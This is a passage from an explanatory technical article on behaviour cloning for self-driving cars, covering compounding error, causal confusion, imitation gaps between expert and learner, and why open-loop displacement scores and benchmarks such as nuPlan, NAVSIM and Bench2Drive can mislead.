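where the drawing is W by H points, B(x, y) is the predicted probability that the car will cover a point, and Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. The more the predicted car overlaps with anything else, the larger the penalty. A similar term penalises overlap with anything that isn't road. The experts never crashed, so on real recordings a network that copies well has almost no overlap, and the penalty soon has nothing left to teach. The invented crashes keep it active.

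They also create a conflict, because the copying loss rewards the network for following a path into a parked car while the penalty discourages it. The researchers tried halving the weight of the copying loss. They also tried switching it off for a random half of the examples, which they called imitation dropout. They then tested each version in simulation on 20 variations of each scenario.

| Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane after starting off-centre |
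|---|---|---|
| Copying only | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never |
| With altered paths | Hits it about half the time | In half the runs |
| With altered paths and penalties | Hits it about half the time | In half the runs |
| The same, copying at half weight | Hits it about half the time | Always |
| The same, with imitation dropout | Hits it in 10 per cent of runs | Always |

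The right-hand column is fairly direct evidence for the theory of compounding error. A policy trained only on good driving never returned to its lane, and adding altered paths to the training, much like ALVINN's shifted images, fixed the runs with lower starting speeds. But those paths did little to help with the parked car. This suggests that drift was only part of the problem there, and that training also didn't push the network strongly enough to avoid the obstacle.

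Twenty runs per scenario is a small test, and in some runs the car started too fast for anyone to avoid the parked vehicle. Imitation dropout also had a drawback. Behind a slow car, the version that used it tried too hard to overtake and twice grazed the left edge of the road, while the version with copying at half weight did better. All five versions managed simple lane-following, stop signs and red lights.

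The dropout version later drove a real car, including through turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues still judged it "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches", and expected that it would need trial and error in simulation to learn to merge.

### Does the square hold up?

Ross and Bagnell used an example to show that a policy with error rate ε can do as badly as the bound allows, but Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that cloning would drive perfectly on this example after a single demonstration. Rajaraman's group built harder examples and showed that, with N demonstrations and |S| possible situations, any method can do worse than the expert by an amount on the order of |S|T²/N, even if it can ask the expert what to do, as DAgger does. In situations that never came up in training, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or what its own actions would lead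 to.

Their setting treats every situation as unrelated to every other, so learning to brake for a red van doesn't help with a blue one. Neural networks do generalise, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed how much this can matter in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They analysed cloning with negative log-likelihood and measured errors over whole drives instead of single steps. If ρ is the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a drive, the extra cost is at most Tρ, because one drive can add at most T. In the earlier example with all the errors at the start, ρ is 0.1 and the cost is again 10. Their new result is that ρ need not grow with the length of the drive. With n demonstrations, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as long as one network of limited complexity makes the decisions at every step. Doubling the length of the drive then doubles the bound instead of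 quadrupling it.

This requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation and a network that can represent that expert exactly. Human drivers fail the first condition when half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Foster and colleagues proved that, for such experts, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with T² unless mistakes are recoverable. In their experiments, they met the second condition by having one network copy another of the same design. Human drivers aren't neural networks of known design, so this condition can't be guaranteed in the same way for them. The kart's simple weighted sum probably couldn't represent Ross's steering exactly, which may be why DAgger helped so much in that experiment.

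A policy can exactly match a driver's choice between braking and not braking, but it can only approximate a steering angle, for example by outputting 3.01 degrees when the driver chose 3. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small differences can grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. In their worst case, a smooth policy that outputs one action per situation has an error over T steps of use that is at least about 1.05^T times its training error, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, that factor is about 130.

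The proof uses two machines that respond differently to the controls. Each has an expert who keeps it steady, but either expert's habits would destabilise the other machine, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which machine it has. Someone who knew the machine could rule out the dangerous policies. Carmakers know well how a car responds to its steering wheel, so the result may matter less for lane-keeping than for dealing with other drivers, whose responses nobody knows in advance.

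Simchowitz and colleagues also found that cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which gives a theoretical reason for training on shifted images and altered paths. In a simulation of their hard case, diffusion policies did better than squared-error cloning, and committing to four or eight actions at a time (action chunking) helped further.

### When a closer fit and more data mislead

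In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) tested cloning on simulated robot arms. They wrote programs that moved the arms somewhat like people do, along smooth, varied paths with occasional mistakes. With these programs, they could generate as many demonstrations as they wanted.

Developers usually stop training when the error on held-back examples starts to rise, because the network has begun overfitting, or memorising its training set, but Park and Levine's policies performed much better at the end of training than at that point. On two tasks, their policies also did worse with more data. On one of these, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly but measurably worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source. Driving researchers had reported something similar in 2019 and suspected biased data, but Park and Levine's two datasets differed only in size.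 The effect persisted in networks four times as large.

Park and Levine do not settle on a cause. They suggest, among other things, that an overfitted network may in effect follow the nearest recorded movement, which keeps the arm close to where the demonstrations went. That fits the theory of compounding error, which another of their experiments supports indirectly. They gave policies the same information at different scales, such as with the position coordinates multiplied by ten. The policies' errors on the demonstrations were almost identical but their success rates differed widely, so two policies with the same ε can drive very differently. Errors in the situations that the policies themselves reached predicted success better.

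Action chunking made an even larger difference. Policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, even with unlimited demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second's worth, did well. Having fewer chances to go astray can't fully explain this, because a policy that chose at every step from a slightly outdated observation also did well, though not as well as chunking. Part of the trouble seems to be that the demonstrator follows a plan that a single observation doesn't reveal. When Park and Levine made the demonstrator plan again at every step, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Giving the policy information about its recent past made it perform worse, possibly through causal confusion. Chunking also has a drawback for a car that it doesn't have for an arm stacking blocks, because a car at 30 miles per hour travels nearly seven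 metres in the half second before the policy chooses again.

Kieto's September experiment is closer to driving. It varied which situations the demonstrations covered in the simulator CARLA. Kieto reports that an early policy, trained on about seven minutes of manual driving, followed the road but crashed in roughly one run in ten. The final training set had 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. A program listed the possible turns from each starting point and recorded each one, so that the turns covered would not depend on the autopilot's random choices. Even so, 89 per cent of the examples showed the car driving straight.

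Kieto reports that the resulting policy drove for hours without a collision and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it. An hour of driving involves 72,000 decisions, far beyond the range where T²ε is informative. The training set included no deliberate recoveries, only starts that were off by up to 25 centimetres and three degrees. But the roads were empty, and Kieto watched the runs without logging them.

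At every step, the simulator also gave the policy 25 points along the centre of the lane, measured from the car's exact position, information a real car would not get so easily. A car that has drifted onto the verge still receives points showing where the road is, so its situation is less unfamiliar than it looks. Kieto has proposed two tests but has not yet run either. One would train the policy on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and 3.3 hours of the same recordings to measure the effect of coverage. The other would remove the lane points to measure how much the policy depends on them.

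## What a recording leaves out about the driver's reasons

A recording shows the scene and the driver's actions, but not the reasons for those actions. When a driver brakes near a crossing, the video may show a pedestrian at the kerb, the car ahead slowing down and a light coming on in the dashboard. Perhaps only the pedestrian made the driver brake, but the network can lower its loss just as well by relying on the light. Sometimes the reason isn't in the recording, because the driver heard, saw or knew something that the sensors didn't capture.

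### The brake light

The dashboard light comes from a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) about two networks of the same design. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after braking, so the network never starts to brake.

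This is *causal confusion*, learning to act on a signal that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. Testing the network on recordings held back from training won't reveal this, because the light and the braking go together there too. In causal inference notation, cloning estimates p(brake | light on), which is close to 1 in the recordings. A network that drives needs p(brake | do(light on)), the chance that the driver would brake if someone else switched the light on. That chance is no higher than at any other moment, since drivers don't brake because of the light.

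De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks: a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, a hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave some of them the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted held-back demonstrations almost perfectly. The scores of the networks without the previous action approached the demonstrator's as the data grew, while the networks that received it needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the networks given the previous action predicted the demonstrator better but played worse.

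The researchers planted the misleading clue themselves, so these tests show that causal confusion can happen but not how common it is.

The researchers propose finding out by experiment which inputs matter. If the input has n features, each may or may not be a cause of the action, which gives 2ⁿ possible explanations. They train a single network to learn a policy for each one by hiding a random set of features at each training step and giving the network a list of the hidden ones. They then run policies that use different features, record the total reward of each run, and use linear regression to estimate which features help. Alternatively, they find the situations where the policies disagree most and ask an expert what to do.

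The method picked out the right features for the valley car and the hopping robot within tens of trial runs. In Pong and UpNDown, trial runs let it do as well as networks that had never seen the misleading number. Asking an expert instead also worked for the car and the robot, but not for the Atari games. It took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands for the robot.

The method has serious limits for a real car. It needs features that separate causes from misleading clues, which camera pixels don't do. For the Atari games, the researchers had another network compress each image into 30 or 50 features, which reduced performance somewhat. When they deliberately mixed the valley car's three inputs, its score after expert questions fell from −140 to −165. Trial runs also require either letting the wrong policies drive, including the one that never brakes for pedestrians,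 or having a simulator good enough to reveal their mistakes.

Some researchers doubt that causal confusion is a separate problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that attributed the failures instead to the distribution shift that a policy's own actions cause. The two explanations overlap, since the misleading brake light does no harm until the network controls the pedals. DAgger helps under either one, because the expert will label a scene "brake" when there is a pedestrian ahead, even if the light is off. But the explanations can suggest different simple fixes. Covering the dashboard would solve the brake-light problem but wouldn't help a car that drifts out of its lane.

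### The car that stays stopped

Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a computer records ten images a second. That yields about 300 pairs in which the car is standing still, and in all but the last one the driver keeps it there. A network that learned only "if the speed is zero, stay put", without using the traffic light, would be right for more than 99 per cent of these pairs. But once it stopped for any reason, it would stay stopped, because its speed would be zero.

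Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* and measured it in the simulator CARLA. Their network received a camera image, a route command and the car's speed. They trained it to minimise the absolute error in its controls, and the single output that does this is the median of the recorded controls. The median throttle while a car is standing still is zero, so a network that doesn't detect the green light tends to keep the car stopped.

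The demonstrations came from a program, not from people. It had the exact position of every car and pedestrian, drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns, stopped for pedestrians less than five metres away, and never changed lanes. So careless driving in the demonstrations can't explain the failures.

The researchers created a benchmark, NoCrash, with 25 routes at three levels of traffic. The car had to reach its destination within a time limit and without a significant collision. Running a red light did not count as a failure. Some tests used the town and weather of the training data, and the hardest used a new town in new weather. The table gives the percentage of successful trips for networks trained on ten hours of driving.

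| Traffic | Familiar town and weather, basic network | The same, with speed prediction | New town and weather, basic network | The same, with speed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty streets | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

To address the inertia problem, the team also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. They kept the speed reading as an input because without it the network could not have told whether to speed up or slow down. Speed prediction encourages the part of the network that processes images to pick up things that go with speed, such as free road ahead or the colour of a traffic light, so the network depends less on the reading. It helped in every row of the results table, but some cars still stopped for good.

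Adding demonstrations often made the results worse. Codevilla and colleagues trained four networks on each of 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and ten hours gave the best results in most conditions. As the amount of data increased, a larger share of trips failed because the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds. On empty streets in the new town and weather, success fell from 91 per cent with ten hours to 55 per cent with 100, while the share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4 to 42 per cent. Crashes became slightly rarer, perhaps partly because the cars spent more time standing still.

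The researchers attribute the drop in success to uneventful driving piling up faster than variety. All their training data came from one town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the extra hours mostly repeated familiar scenes. The networks also reacted better to vehicles of common models and colours than to unusual ones. The drop was much larger than the one Park and Levine found with robot arms and unbiased data, and the jump in trips that ran out of time suggests that stopped cars caused much of the drop.

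More data still helped in familiar conditions, where training on 100 hours instead of ten cut the share of lights that the car crossed on red from 47 to 27 per cent. In the new town and weather, it raised the share from 64 to 78 per cent. The best networks had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks that started without those weights got their best overall results with 100 hours, but still did worse than networks that started with them and trained on less driving data.

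Even networks trained on the same ten hours with the same settings could drive quite differently. The researchers compared two that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. One used more throttle and ran into the back of other cars more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no threat and ran out of time. The team reports that over 12 training runs, success in dense traffic could change by up to 42 per cent, or 38 per cent with the ImageNet start. On empty streets, the ImageNet start reduced the variation from 23 to 4 per cent. Such variation would be expected if the recordings fit several explanations of the driver's behaviour about equally well and a network learns one of them by chance. If two methods are compared using one training run each, the difference between them may therefore be due to chance.

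### Why more history can hurt

A single image can't show whether a cyclist is speeding up, or that a child has just disappeared behind a van. Giving the network earlier images can supply this information, but it also reveals what the driver was just doing, which is usually the best predictor of what the driver does next. If a driver presses or releases the brake four times a minute and the network makes ten decisions a second, repeating the previous action is right 596 times out of 600, failing only when the driver responds to something.

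*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem. It is a form of causal confusion that can occur without a brake light, because the network can infer the previous action from changes in the view.

De Haan and colleagues point to an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained the same network to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without the car's recent path as an input. With the path, the network was better at predicting driving it hadn't been trained on, but it drove only about half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. The number of collisions varied a lot, and Wang's team did not test what the network relied on. Still, causal confusion would produce this pattern of better prediction and worse driving.

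An easy remedy is to hide the past from the network during some of its training. According to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), Bansal and colleagues' ChauffeurNet hid the car's past positions in half of its training examples. In de Haan's tests, random hiding helped on some tasks, but less than finding the right features did. Hiding one signal can also cause the network to rely on a substitute. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy copied the last speed command, and when the researchers withheld that command, the policy used the drone's measured speed instead. Another approach, which *Aero-VPA* adapts from earlier work, gives more weight in training to the moments when the demonstrator's action changes.

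Newer robot policies don't always fail by copying their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that diffusion policies with long histories depended on past actions less than the demonstrators did. Long histories still often made policies perform worse. One reason may be that the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length, so the demonstrations cover only a small share of them. According to *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026), *BPP* (2026) found that this limited coverage leads policies to rely on accidental patterns. *BPP*'s remedy is to show the policy only a few key moments from the past. But in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), policies with long histories matched those with short ones under suitable training choices.

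*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* concludes that each kind of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and that no fix has been shown to work on another kind. DAgger is the general remedy, but it is expensive. Some developers hope that vision-language models, which process both images and text, will understand scenes well enough to avoid such shortcuts. These models improve driving in closed-loop tests, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cautions that the improvement may come from new shortcuts in the language rather than from reasoning about causes.

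### When the driver knows more than the car

Causal confusion arises when the recording contains the driver's true reason along with misleading cues. If the true reason is missing, even a network that uses its input as well as possible can learn the wrong behaviour.

*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives in fog after learning from a driver in clear weather. The driver could see far ahead and went fast. The car can't see far and should slow down, but no demonstration shows a driver slowing down because of poor visibility. The researchers call such a difference between what the expert and the learner can observe an imitation gap.

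Some invented numbers show how costly this can be. Suppose that something blocks the road ahead one time in 20, too far off for the network to see. The driver sees it and stops, and otherwise keeps up speed. Driving fast is worth 10 on a clear road and −1,000 on a blocked one, stopping is worth 0, and driving slowly is worth 6 in either case. The driver averages 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The network sees the same thing in both cases, so it learns to drive fast 95 per cent of the time and stop the rest, whatever lies ahead. Its average is

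0.95 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000) = −38.5

Driving slowly would have earned it 6. More recordings won't teach it to do so. If s is the full situation, o is what the network observes and π* is the driver's policy, cloning learns

π(a | o) = Σₛ p(s | o) · π*(a | s)

that is, the driver's actions averaged over everything the network can't see, a quantity that *Racing the Clock* (2026) also uses to describe the gap. Since the driver never goes slowly in any situation s, every term for "slow" is zero, and so is the sum. DAgger doesn't help here either, because an expert who can see that the road is clear will label the scene "keep going".

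People slow down in fog, so recordings of foggy drives would supply the missing behaviour. Recordings made with mud on a camera lens would not, because the driver can still see clearly and has no reason to slow down. Grislain and colleagues mention horns, which a driver can hear but a car without microphones cannot. Conversely, a car's sensors may detect things in the driver's blind spots.

The researchers first isolated the problem in a simulated maze of 13 by 13 squares. The expert always knew where the goal was and went straight to it, but the learner could see the goal only when it was close. To do well, the learner had to explore, which the expert never did, so cloning failed. When both had the same view, even the limited one, cloning quickly reached the best possible score, which showed that the failure came from the mismatch between their views rather than from the lack of information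 itself.

Grislain and colleagues' driving benchmark uses recordings of human drivers and runs on Waymax, a simulator built on more than 570 hours of traffic that Waymo recorded in six American cities and cut into scenes of about nine seconds. They trained on 152,808 scenes and tested on 44,097. They widened the gap between what the human driver could see and what the network received by restricting the network's input, for example to everything within four metres. They compared cloning alone with cloning plus reinforcement learning, which subtracted a point for each time step in which the car overlapped another vehicle and a point for each time step in which it was off the road. The table gives the percentage of time steps with each fault.

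| What the network receives | Off the road, cloning alone | Off the road, with penalties | Overlapping a vehicle, cloning alone | Overlapping a vehicle, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the recording | 2.54 | 2.13 | 5.06 | 4.80 |
| A circle of 6 metres | 1.68 | 1.13 | 5.31 | 5.09 |
| A circle of 4 metres | 2.15 | 0.77 | 5.45 | 5.28 |
| A 120-degree cone of 4 metres | 2.39 | 1.10 | 5.73 | 3.70 |
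| Its own position, with errors of around 3 metres | 2.96 | 2.39 | 5.02 | 4.66 |
| Other vehicles, each hidden 70 per cent of the time | 2.71 | 2.20 | 5.30 | 4.95 |

The penalties helped in every case, but this alone is weak evidence for an imitation gap, because reinforcement learning also lets the network practise recovering from its own errors, which would help even if it saw exactly what the driver saw. The penalties also helped more when the view was narrow, which is better evidence. They cut time spent off the road by 16 per cent with the full recording, but by more than half with a four-metre circle or cone. With the cone, they also cut overlaps by about a third, compared with 3 to 7 per cent with the other views, and the policy moved further from what the human drivers had done. Policies trained with penalties braked hard when something entered their view, whereas the human drivers,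 who had seen it earlier, braked smoothly.

Under cloning alone, cars with a six-metre view left the road less often than cars with the full recording, which is not what we would expect from an imitation gap. All the policies also drove poorly, hitting another vehicle in 21 to 25 per cent of the scenes.

### Limiting what the expert knows

When the expert is a program, developers can also close the gap by changing the information the expert receives. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, did this in CARLA. It started with PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the exact position and speed of everything around it. The student was a network that drives from camera and lidar data.

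PDM-Lite drives well, but its driving is hard to learn from. It brakes for pedestrians hidden from the student's camera, so the student's training data shows braking on an apparently empty road, and the student may learn to associate it with some irrelevant detail. This difference in information can itself cause causal confusion. PDM-Lite is also given the speed of every other car, so it can safely pass them with very little room to spare, which a student that has to estimate those speeds can't do safely.

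The team's new expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It brakes for nearby hazards without waiting for an exact calculation to show a collision, and leaves more room when turning across oncoming traffic. It also slows down at night and in heavy rain, giving the student the kind of demonstration that the fog example lacked.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same student on the same amount of data from each expert. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. On routes of about two kilometres, the student's average score rose from 22.5 with the old expert's data to 34.1 with the new expert's. On routes of about 150 metres, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9, probably because short routes leave less time for things to go wrong. The new expert drove about as well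 as the old one, scoring 73 on the long routes and 97 on the short ones, so the student's gain came from demonstrations that were easier to learn from.

The student also had less information than the expert about where to go. The expert had a detailed route, while the student had a single point to aim for and sometimes steered straight at it even when it lay inside an obstacle. The researchers changed how the network used the point, then gave it three points instead of one. These two changes raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3. However, they also made the student leave its route more often, because heading for the point had helped it get back.

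The final system reached 62 on the long routes and 95 on the short ones, but it also had more training data and more sensors, so those figures don't show how much closing the gap helped. It completed 87 per cent of the short routes without an infraction, compared with the expert's 97 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. A programmer can remove a hidden pedestrian from a program's input, but a human driver who has noticed the pedestrian will brake, and the recording will show a driver braking for no visible reason.

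## Why closeness to the recorded driver is a weak measure of good driving

A quick way to check a copied policy is to measure how far its planned path lies from the path the recorded driver took. This distance is the *displacement error*. If the policy plans to be at (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) at time t and the recorded car was at (xₜ, yₜ), the average displacement error over T moments is

(1/T) Σₜ √((x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)²)

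Suppose the recorded car drove straight and had covered 10, 20 and 30 metres after one, two and three seconds. The policy plans to be 10 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the left after one second, 20.6 ahead and 0.8 to the left after two, and 31.2 ahead and 0.9 to the left after three. The two paths are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres apart at those times, so the average displacement error is 1 metre.

Measuring how far a planned path is from the recorded driver's path is easy because it needs only a recording, but it leaves out what the car would meet on the way. If the plan is 1 metre to the left of the recorded path, the error is 1 metre whether that space is empty or a cyclist is riding there. The plan is harmless in the first case, but in the second the car may hit the cyclist.

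A safe choice that the driver didn't make also counts as an error. Half the drivers passed the fallen branch 1.5 metres to the left, and half passed it 1.5 metres to the right. If the recorded driver went left, a plan to go right has a displacement error of 3 metres at the branch. A plan to drive straight into the branch scores better, with an error of only 1.5 metres.

### Scoring well without cameras

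In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed that a network needs very little information to get a low displacement error. They used nuScenes, a set of recorded drives that researchers commonly used to compare end-to-end systems' plans for the next three seconds. Their network, Ego-MLP, received the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a command such as "turn left", but no camera images, so it couldn't detect a pedestrian or a bend.

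The table compares it with UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end systems that use cameras, and with a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed. "Motion data" means the system also received the car's own speed and motion.

| Method | Average displacement error (metres) | Plans that hit another road user or obstacle (per cent) | Plans that hit the kerb (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
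| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD, cameras and motion data | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD, cameras and motion data | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

Ego-MLP had the lowest displacement error in the table and about as few collisions as the best camera systems. Even always predicting that the car would drive straight on gave a lower error than either camera-only system. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to the nuScenes data, because 73.9 per cent of it is straight driving, where the car's current motion is a good guide to the next three seconds.

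They also tested how much VAD used its cameras. When they replaced every image with a blank one, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD relied far more on its speed reading than on its cameras. This shortcut is similar to those that causal confusion produces, and the usual test had not revealed it.

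The researchers added the kerb column, which shows that the network without cameras hit the kerb nearly twice as often as UniAD with motion data. They also trained a simple camera system of their own to recognise the road layout. This cut its kerb collision rate from 4.26 to 2.60 per cent but raised its displacement error from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, so a developer who looked only at displacement would have rejected the change.

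The kerb collision rate isn't a good measure on its own either. When the researchers set VAD's speed reading to zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its kerb collision rate fell to 1.23 per cent, lower than any figure in the table.

### When the planner has to drive

All of Li and colleagues' tests were open-loop, so none of the systems drove. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran the same planners in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving and divided into 15-second scenarios. nuPlan gives planners an accurate map and the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images.

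nuPlan's open-loop score depends on how far the planned position and heading are from the driver's over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score combines progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision, and usually drops to zero if the car causes a crash. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
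|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, with learned corrections) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The recorded driver's own path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model dates from 2000. It keeps the car on the centre line of its lane and sets the acceleration to

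a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap it tries to keep. An engineer picks a and δ by hand. The car accelerates on an open road, eases off near the target speed and brakes when the gap gets too small. This one formula had the lowest open-loop score in the table, yet it beat every learned planner when it drove.

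PDM-Closed, the researchers' own planner, extends the formula. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each of the 15 resulting paths four seconds ahead, and picks the one with the best score. If even that path would lead to a crash within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

PDM-Hybrid shows most clearly that a planner's open-loop score can rise without any change in its driving. The planner makes a new plan at every step of the simulation, and the controller that moves the car uses only the first two seconds of each plan. Dauner and colleagues took PDM-Closed's plans and used a network to make only the part after two seconds more like human driving. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, but the car drove exactly as before. An early version of this planner won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams because the ranking averaged the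 open-loop and closed-loop scores.

These results don't show that rules drive better than learned policies in general. The planners' perfect information suits rules, and none of the researchers' planners can change lanes. PDM-Closed also picks its path with a formula close to the one used to score it. The Intelligent Driver Model doesn't have that advantage, but it also controls the other cars in the tests where traffic reacts. With recorded traffic, it beat PlanCNN by only three points. The evidence that open-loop scores mislead is stronger, because it doesn't depend on which kind of planner ranked first.

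The recorded driver's path scored only 80 when the simulated traffic reacted to the car. The simulator's controller sometimes let the car drift off the path, and the other cars presumably no longer left the gaps that the driver had used.

The two kinds of test can still give conflicting results for a modern system. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning in words before it plans a path. Removing the reasoning brought its plans 3.3 per cent closer to the recorded drives, by a measure based on displacement. But in simulation it got through only 243 of 300 scenes without leaving the road or causing a crash, compared with 252 when it used reasoning. They ran each scene once, so a difference of nine could be chance. Their own method, which adjusts how strongly the reasoning steers the plan, improved both results,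 bringing the plans 16.5 per cent closer to the recorded drives and getting through 262 scenes.

### Benchmarks and scores in 2026

Many researchers now use NAVSIM, which scores a plan by what would happen if the car followed it. The planner sees a recorded scene once and plans four seconds ahead. A simulator then drives the car along the plan while everyone else moves as recorded. As Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, set it out, the score is

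NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is zero if the car causes a collision, or a half if it hits a stationary object. DAC is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. EP, TTC and C measure progress, time to collision and comfort. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

A network given only the car's own motion can't do well on this test. Zhu and colleagues measured a score of 66.4 for one such network, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser, an older system that uses cameras and lidar.

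The best systems now score about as well as human drivers on NAVSIM's standard set of 12,146 scenes (*SV-WAM*, 2026). *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 94.8 for recorded human drivers. *WTR-Drive* (2026) reports 94.66, and Zhu's team measured 94.9 for a version of the DrivoR planner that searches for high-scoring paths.

NAVSIM's second version adds a harder set of 450 scenes. After its first plan, the planner must continue from positions the recorded driver never reached, using artificial images of the view from there. This tests whether it can recover from its own errors. Sun, Li and colleagues got their best score, 50.9, by giving DrivoR their method of looking more closely along each candidate path. Their own GGDriver scored 48.6 and the original DrivoR 48.3. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that scores on this set vary by about a point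 either way between training runs, so GGDriver and the original DrivoR are effectively tied.

Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, is a common closed-loop test. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), a system that runs on top of existing driving models, scores 97.7 out of 100 on it and 90.3 on Fail2Drive, which has more unusual situations. GGDriver has a near-human score on NAVSIM's standard scenes but gets 72.2 on Bench2Drive. NAVSIM and Bench2Drive differ in many ways besides whether the planner drives the car, but a high rank on one doesn't guarantee a high rank on the other.

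These tests also have faults. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, so a car that stopped for no reason and never started again would get a high score. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort score and time spent standing still was 0.97.

The first version of the NAVSIM benchmark does not score whether a car drives on the correct side of the road. Zhu's team built 42 pairs of plans with similar progress, collisions and comfort, but one plan in each pair travelled against the traffic direction, for an average of 8.8 metres. The two groups had almost identical average scores. When developers trained a planner called ReCogDrive to raise its score, the score rose from 86.3 to 90.5, but the planner kept to the correct direction slightly less often. Another planner,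 NoRD, improved in both score and direction, so training for the score doesn't always make the unmeasured behaviour worse. NAVSIM's second version does check direction.

### Asking people to rate the paths

Automatic checks need data on where everything is and what counts as road. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WOD-E2E* that such checks often fail in rare situations. For example, it is hard to calculate the time to collision with a flock of birds, and a car may have to leave the road to avoid a crash. Their team at Waymo therefore built a dataset of 4,021 clips of rare events and asked people to rate possible paths.

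They tested their method for finding such events on about 6.4 million miles of driving. Software picked out 6,888 of those miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of them, or about 0.03 per cent of the total. The clips cover 11 types of situation, including roadworks, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in. The recorded driver is a person in some clips and Waymo's own software in others.

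For each clip, labellers first pick the moment when the car faces an important decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 paths from that point, and software narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The labellers choose one path they consider right for the situation and two others that may be worse. Each path lasts five seconds and starts with a score of 10. Raters take off two points for a problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when a path has several faults.

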